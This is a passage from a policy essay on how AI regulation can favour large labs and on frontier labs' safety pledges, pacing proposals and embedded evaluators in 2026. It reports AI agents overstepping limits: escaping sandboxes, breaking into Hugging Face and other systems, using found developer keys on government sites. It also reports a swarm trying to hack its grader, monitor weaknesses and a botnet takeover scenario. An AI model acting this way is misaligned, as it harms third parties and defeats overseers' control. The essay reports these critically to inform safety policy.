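A large lab can also book up the available assessors, as the large labs did in the hacking test example. Salop and Scheffman list bidding for necessary inputs as one way to raise a competitor's costs. A lab could do this without meaning to by hiring several evaluators to work in-house all year. Limits on advance bookings and a public fund to train more assessors would help without making the assessment less strict.

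Liability has a less predictable effect. A small company with $40 million in assets cannot pay a $1 billion judgment, so the threat of one may deter it less than it deters Google. If the law also requires every developer to carry $1 billion of insurance, the small company may not find coverage it can afford. Customers worried about legal risk, such as hospitals, may also choose a large lab because it could pay compensation or has a bigger compliance department. An open-weight developer has an additional problem if the law holds it responsible for what strangers do with altered copies of its model.

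The trigger for a rule can matter as much as its contents. One common trigger is a compute threshold, which applies a law only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. A high threshold burdens only the leading firms and can help the firms behind them, which gives those firms a commercial reason to support it. But a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $10 million in less than seven years. Unless someone updates the law, the leaders could then gain from a rule that originally applied only to them.

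### What happened after other safety rules

Economists have closely studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies collect and share personal data. Since May 2018, regulators have been able to enforce it with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018 for services such as advertising and counting visitors. The researchers visited the sites repeatedly through a connection that made them look like a French user. One week after enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, and concentration, which measures how far a few firms dominate a market, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted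 for much of the increase.

Both companies could benefit from the law without having written it. A website that wanted to limit its legal risk could drop a little-known vendor and keep Google. Johnson and colleagues found the same rise in concentration whether or not a site asked users for consent, which suggests that the websites' choices caused it rather than their visitors' choices. A second study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained it.

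Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, but advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. European regulators issued no fines in this sector until late 2020, so websites may have expected strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come. If so, a strictly enforced AI law could have a more lasting effect on concentration. The study shows that the largest firms gained market share, but it did not observe vendors' prices, so it cannot show whether those firms charged customers more.

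Small app developers fared worse. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies probably does not explain the drop in launches. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

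The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them may have mattered little. The drop in new apps mattered more, because nobody could tell in advance which would succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps. The estimate depends on their economic model and leaves out privacy benefits that consumers do not notice. They also found that apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

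This is a warning for AI regulators, who cannot know which small lab would have become a serious competitor. But the same percentages are unlikely to apply to frontier AI. App stores were receiving about 200,000 new apps a quarter, many from tiny businesses, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, with or without a law.

The evidence on profits is more mixed. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies outside the EU according to how much their industries sold to European consumers. Technology firms with more exposure to the GDPR lost 2.1% of their profits but no sales, and smaller companies bore most of the burden. The effect faded after a year, and they do not claim to have proved that the law caused it. If higher prices had more than covered the average firm's compliance costs, its profits would have risen. Some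 giants may still have gained, but one of them, Amazon, sponsored a review that criticized the law. The review, described in MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025), found that compliance costs had cut the profits of small and medium-sized firms, and Amazon may have been concerned about its own costs too.

American toy testing is a closer parallel to a rule that requires outside assessment. After a wave of recalls over lead in 2007, Congress passed a law in 2008 that made toy companies send their products to independent laboratories. Six of the recalls involved Mattel, the country's largest toymaker, and covered more than 2 million toys. Yet the Consumer Product Safety Commission let Mattel use its own laboratories, the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* reported in 2009. Smaller companies had to pay for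 outside tests, which cost from several hundred to many thousands of dollars. They also had to wait because the laboratories struggled to keep up with demand, according to Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*.

Any company could apply for the same treatment, but only one with its own laboratory could use it. *Plastic Politics*, an opinion piece in Reason, puts Mattel's spending on lobbying for the provision at $1 million. Jill Chuckas, who made baby bibs at home in Connecticut, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the arrangement was "not fair", since Mattel's laboratories had missed the original problems. Mattel blamed outside vendors for the recalls, and told the Los Angeles Times that having testers close to its production lines let it do more testing than any other toy company.

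The provision did include safeguards. The CPSC had to find that a company's laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one (Ewell, 2009, *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*). The laboratory also had to protect its results from the company's influence, report any interference at once and let staff make confidential complaints. After reviewing documents such as training records and quality manuals, a four-person committee unanimously recommended seven Mattel laboratories for accreditation. A large AI lab could argue for the same arrangement on the same grounds, because its own staff know the model best. This would give the lab a large cost advantage, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether its testing was free of company influence.

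Congress later gave the smallest toymakers some relief. Under CPSC limits, a company qualifies in 2026 if its 2025 revenue was no more than $1,480,296 and it makes no more than 7,500 units of the product. Even then, some products need outside tests. About 2,300 businesses registered in 2019, according to the CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, although its staff had expected the testing rule to affect tens of thousands of small firms. Many manufacturers that count as small under the government's general definition earn too much to qualify. As in the $500 million example, these mid-sized firms are too big for the exemption but small enough that the rule burdens them heavily.

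The CPSC also dropped some unnecessary tests. It decided, for example, that wood and most fabrics do not contain enough lead to need testing, which saved every company money but probably helped small ones most. An AI regulator could similarly skip biological weapons tests for a model that only transcribes speech. The toy review shows that testing costs fell hardest on small producers, but it does not establish that Mattel raised its prices or gained market share as a result.

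The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, divided the tobacco industry. Philip Morris, whose Marlboro was the leading brand, supported it. Its main competitors opposed it, and some critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Opponents argued that limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win over Marlboro smokers. The law also treated products already on sale in February 2007 more leniently than newer ones, which needed the agency's clearance.

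Evidence from before 2009 makes the critics' argument plausible. Johnson and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found higher concentration in cigarette markets after advertising restrictions, though these studies cannot show what the 2009 law did. Less competition also has an unusual effect in this market, because higher cigarette prices lead some people to smoke less. A price rise that benefits Philip Morris may therefore also benefit public health. A higher price for AI would keep a hospital from using a good model at least as easily as it would stop an attacker.

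### When the public gains too

A company's commercial interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. In the 1980s DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1986 it publicly backed an international limit on them. DuPont had the research capacity to develop substitutes, and a worldwide limit would create a market for them while binding its foreign competitors. Governments agreed on a limit the next year in the Montreal Protocol, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's terms, but the Baptists were right that the ozone layer needed protection. Governments later tightened the limits to a near-total ban, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

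DuPont's interest probably made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree on, but the treaty rested on evidence from scientists outside the industry, who had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica. The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which eased the burden on poorer producers, though it restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Independent evidence about AI is weaker, because outsiders often need a lab's permission to examine an unreleased model.

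*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts a similar point about domestic regulation from the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that rules with good overall effects on health or safety can still reduce competition. US drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Such rules may still be worth having, but the lost competition should be weighed against the protection they provide.

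Suppose the invented AI law costs customers $100 million a year in higher prices, and its tests reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $500 million a year, so the law is worth having even if the large lab supported it out of greed. But suppose the government could keep the small firms in business, with the same tests, by spending $10 million a year on extra assessors and help with fees. Customers would then get the same protection without the $100 million price rise, and a large lab that cared only about safety would have no reason to object.

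## What have the labs promised together, and have they kept to it?

The leading labs have made four joint safety pledges since July 2023 and set up one permanent organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. They have kept the easy promises, such as sharing warnings and publishing safety policies, better than those that could delay a product. The pledges themselves carry no fines, and until 2026 none of them required a company to hire an outside auditor.

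| | Companies | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Nobody | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4, later 6 | The members | None made public |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Nobody | None in the pledge |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | An auditor each company hires | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 5, by press reports | Nobody | None |

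### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

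The promises were loosely worded. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, so a company behind the leaders could sign without having to do much. The text also did not define how much testing was enough.

The most careful attempt to grade the companies is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and used it to score what each of the 16 companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

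A zero on this scale means that a company published nothing that earned a point, not that its model weights are easy to steal. Labs have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights and some reason to keep their security measures private, so the low scores are better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promise than that the companies broke it.

High scores have the opposite weakness, because a company can earn points for describing a test that it rushed. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the models broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives had called for faster testing, which lacked appropriate security checks. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's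 public disclosures.

The companies meant the 2023 promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody in government now oversees them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when Anthropic removed a page about the promises from its website in early 2025, and Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The voluntary pre-release access scheme of June 2026 is a successor of sorts to the testing promise. The law firm Skadden sees it as a continuation of the 2023 approach, with the focus moved to cybersecurity and national security (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

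### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Its founders wanted it to advance safety research, identify best practices, and help share information within the industry and with lawmakers, academics and civil society, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. No other company had joined by June 2026, so the Forum still had no member from Europe or China.

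The members' information-sharing agreement leaves out lawmakers and academics, whom the founders originally aimed to include. The exchange of jailbreaks seems to be working, but the evidence comes from the Forum itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether a member has withheld a warning.

This kind of cooperation lasts because each lab gives up little and gets something back. Sending a rival a file of jailbreaks takes a few days of staff time, and the rival sends back its own file. A public scandal over one lab's chatbot may also frighten the other labs' customers, so each lab gains a little when its rivals fix their weaknesses. Delaying a model is much more expensive. If the invented large lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue delayed a model by a month and lost only a tenth of that month's sales, the delay would cost it about $167 million.

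The labs also face some common threats. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that a Senate proposal from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies a limited antitrust exemption to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. A spy who copies a model endangers the public and also takes the lab's most valuable product, so the labs would want to exchange warnings about espionage even if they cared nothing for safety.

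The labs began working together without waiting for the exemption. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and that collective safety outweighed the need for an exemption. He compared the arrangement to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

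Some warnings give away more to competitors, because news of a dangerous capability also reveals how good a lab's next model is. Most of the exchanges the Forum has described were less revealing. Members may also have shared more revealing warnings, and they would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the strongest promise the labs have made together. Sixteen companies signed them on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. The signatories were more varied than in 2023, and included Mistral, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more companies signed later.

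Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of severe risk the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below these thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework. They included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and xAI, but not Mistral, Samsung or Zhipu. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and took about six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

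In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

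These criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 35% does not prove that a company broke its promise. But the missing pause thresholds are hard to excuse, because the promise not to develop or deploy depends on them. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks, so cost and difficulty do not fully explain the low scores.

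Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report and published one some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. No government or other body had the job of deciding who was right, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

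The promise to stop has weakened since 2024. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI and Google have clauses that let them consider rivals' weaker safeguards. None of this clearly violates the Seoul text, because each company sets its own thresholds and may change them. In principle, a company could comply indefinitely by raising its threshold whenever a model came near it.

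Publishing, by contrast, is now a legal duty for some signatories. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The invented large lab takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law also allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A lab can therefore avoid a fine for ignoring its own threshold at launch by changing the threshold first.

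### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

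- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

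The item about models breaking into systems was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The outside auditor is the main improvement on the earlier pledges. The 2023 commitments included outside testing of models, but they didn't require anyone outside a company to check whether its own controls worked. The second and fourth layers could also help with the kind of failure that the New York Times described at OpenAI. An executive in a hurry cannot so easily ignore a warning from an internal team that reports to independent directors.

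In other ways the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. It has no risk thresholds, and no company promises to withhold a model if the auditor finds a fault. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired may hesitate to report a fault shortly before a launch. The findings go to the board, and none of the four layers includes a duty to publish them.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency can sue companies for deceiving their customers, and a false safety promise might count as deception. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would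 reduce the risks. A private lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach was already under way, and it may give the labs a stronger reason to be careful than the Accord does.

The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei, who had wanted the labs to slow down together, called the Accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used almost the same words. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

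The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set themselves deadlines. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

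Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so Stan's description fits the facts better. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release several models before an auditor had assessed anything.

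None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the companies will meet them. The first ones look easy to meet. Anthropic, for example, already brings in outside evaluators before a launch and might need little more than a new contract. The January standards are harder to judge, because the phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves open whether the six companies will share one standard or each write its own.

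That difference matters to companies outside the Accord. If each signatory writes its own standard, Cohere or Moonshot loses nothing. But the six also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices, and the Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Standards that six large companies wrote for themselves could then apply to everyone. Cohere signed both earlier pledges but is not among the six, and neither are Amazon and Microsoft, although both belong to the Forum.

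Open-weight developers have the most reason to watch those meetings, because the Accord calls for monitoring after release, which they cannot do. Meta signed the Accord despite having released open-weight models for years, so it presumably expects the controls to take a form it can accept. Smaller open-weight firms don't take part in the meetings, so they can't ask there for controls they could meet.

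### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is also the vaguest. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private conferences, then held confidential talks on a set of principles and published ten of them on 4 December. They call for human accountability, "prudence at the frontier", a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and AI that serves people and the environment. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

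It is unclear who has promised what. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants but does not list signatories. LaCasse cites a BBC report that all of these companies except Amazon have signed. The foundation writes that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

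The principles contain no test that a company could fail. A lab that releases a model after one week of checks and one that waits six months could both claim to have shown prudence. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles, saying that developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress", but no company agreed to change how quickly it develops or releases models. The principles may still influence what the British government proposes later. They are unlikely to harm a competitor, because they do not require anyone to buy, test or disclose anything.

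### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Whether a company signed the pledges is a poor guide to how careful it is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their practices. For the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+; Google DeepMind a C; xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D; and Alibaba a D−. Meta, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, got the same grade as DeepSeek, which had signed neither.

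The grades reflect the experts' judgement, and the institute has a strong view, having called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI training. The grades also predate Anthropic's new policy and the break-in at Hugging Face. Still, the gap between the top three companies and the rest is wide, and it is hard to attribute this to the pledges because companies in both groups had signed them. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

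Labs tend to keep the promises that put them at little disadvantage. Forum members still share jailbreaks, and most of the Seoul signatories published a framework. But few of the signatories wrote down when they would stop, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. This fits the two-lab game, since a lab that shares a jailbreak loses almost nothing if its rival shares none in return.

There are exceptions. OpenAI accepted costly monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, and three labs disclosed break-ins that embarrassed them, though some of the victims might have gone public anyway. Information sharing may also be less durable than it looks. Anyone could read the new version when Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, but if a Forum member stopped sending its most useful warnings, the other members might not find out for months, and the public might never know.

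The Accord's promise to use auditors has features of both kinds of promise. Hiring an auditor costs a large lab very little, so all six companies will probably do it by the end of December. Acting on the audit becomes expensive if the auditor finds a serious fault in a finished model while a rival is about to launch. The Accord requires the company to fix the fault, but not to delay the model's release until it has.

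## What did the 2026 proposal to slow the frontier ask for, and what followed?

None of the labs' joint pledges limits how fast they may improve their models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the labs slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him within about a day. By early December, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and the company had announced two short delays of its own. But the labs had announced no agreement to slow down and had released four major models within three weeks.

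### The two reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei first argues that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because labs now use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on its successor, safety teams have less time to study one model before the next arrives. Amodei fears that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

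His second reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

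He thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so researchers could not study how to prevent either. Now researchers can, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Many employees of frontier AI companies had already made a similar request. In July, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. This request was more cautious than Amodei's because it left open when to use those tools.

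### Three steps and one promise

Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic bound itself only to the first.

| Step | Anthropic's own promise in September | What Amodei asked of others | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders continuing, employee-like access | Governments should require the same of other frontier labs | Begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
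| Coordination among labs in democracies | None | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Talks on standards, no announced limit |
| Coordination between governments | None | Democracies should seek agreements with authoritarian states, with checks on compliance | The US and China agreed to share information on AI dangers |

The first step would make promises made under the other two easier to check. Evaluators would watch how a lab trains its models and also test the finished product. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

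In September Anthropic did not promise to train any model more slowly or release it later, so it could launch a stronger model in November without breaking a promise. Two months after the essay, Leicht (2026) supported pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* but complained that "no one knows what that means". Until somebody defines the pace, a lab can endorse pacing without giving anything up.

### The replies

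Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote, in a post that Grech (2026) quotes in *Dario Is Right*. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

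Of the three, only Altman promised to take action. He matched the step Anthropic had already taken and, like Amodei, did not specify a limit on his own company's progress.

President Trump rejected the proposal. Grech reports that two days after the essay, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. This was a serious setback for the second step, because Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and the labs were seeking a waiver from competition law.

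Trump was more willing to talk to China, and he and President Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers. Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could help each country respond to an accident, but it does not require either to slow down.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some work before Amodei's essay appeared. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that the pause covered only part of the company's training.

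OpenAI paused training of its latest models a second time in late September (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon dates the first pause to July, so it may have begun some weeks before the press reported it. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal websites. In one case they found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

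Within hours of the disclosure, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. It stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although a lab that delays alone loses in the two-lab game. Lawmakers and experts were pressing it to slow down, and another incident could have hurt it more than losing a few weeks of training, so the pauses may have served its commercial interests as well as safety.

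OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would count as enough protection. It released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after announcing the second pause. The company may have finished most of that model's training earlier, so the release date does not show how long the pause lasted.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic acted quickly on its one promise. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working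 with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and talking to Hugging Face.

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. METR took no payment for its largest study at Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. Accenture is a less obvious choice, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

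Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have set up at Anthropic, and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still withhold evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. That could well be true, and it would be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers cannot check it.

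The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

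The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Still, the finding supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down. It also shows that his own company had slowed little when he gave that reason.

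A companion study suggests that outsiders can correct a lab's account of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, judging that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). This could matter commercially because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply to models that greatly speed up AI progress.

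Dave Karpf doubts that such arrangements can restrain a lab. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that supervisors sit inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose severe fines. He thinks Anthropic's evaluators will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also expects that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

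METR's experience partly supports this. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could disclose this but could not insist on the check. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

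On the other hand, METR published a conclusion that embarrassed its host, Anthropic. A typical headline, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), contrasted the finding with Amodei's appeal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

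Private evaluators can therefore expose a problem, but they cannot make a lab release the evidence or stop training. A law requiring labs to admit evaluators, with penalties for obstruction, would answer much of Karpf's objection. Amodei has since included this requirement in his proposed principles for legislation. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the full findings without passing a new law, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested with Mowshowitz's support.

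### A two-week wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic also announced two limits on its own work. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. It calls this wait an experiment. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

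The 14-day wait directly slows recursive self-improvement by keeping a newly trained model out of capabilities research while the safety team can study it. The wait applies again to each later model that advances the frontier, so the delays add up.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled both measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). These are his median estimates of how far each would push back two milestones:

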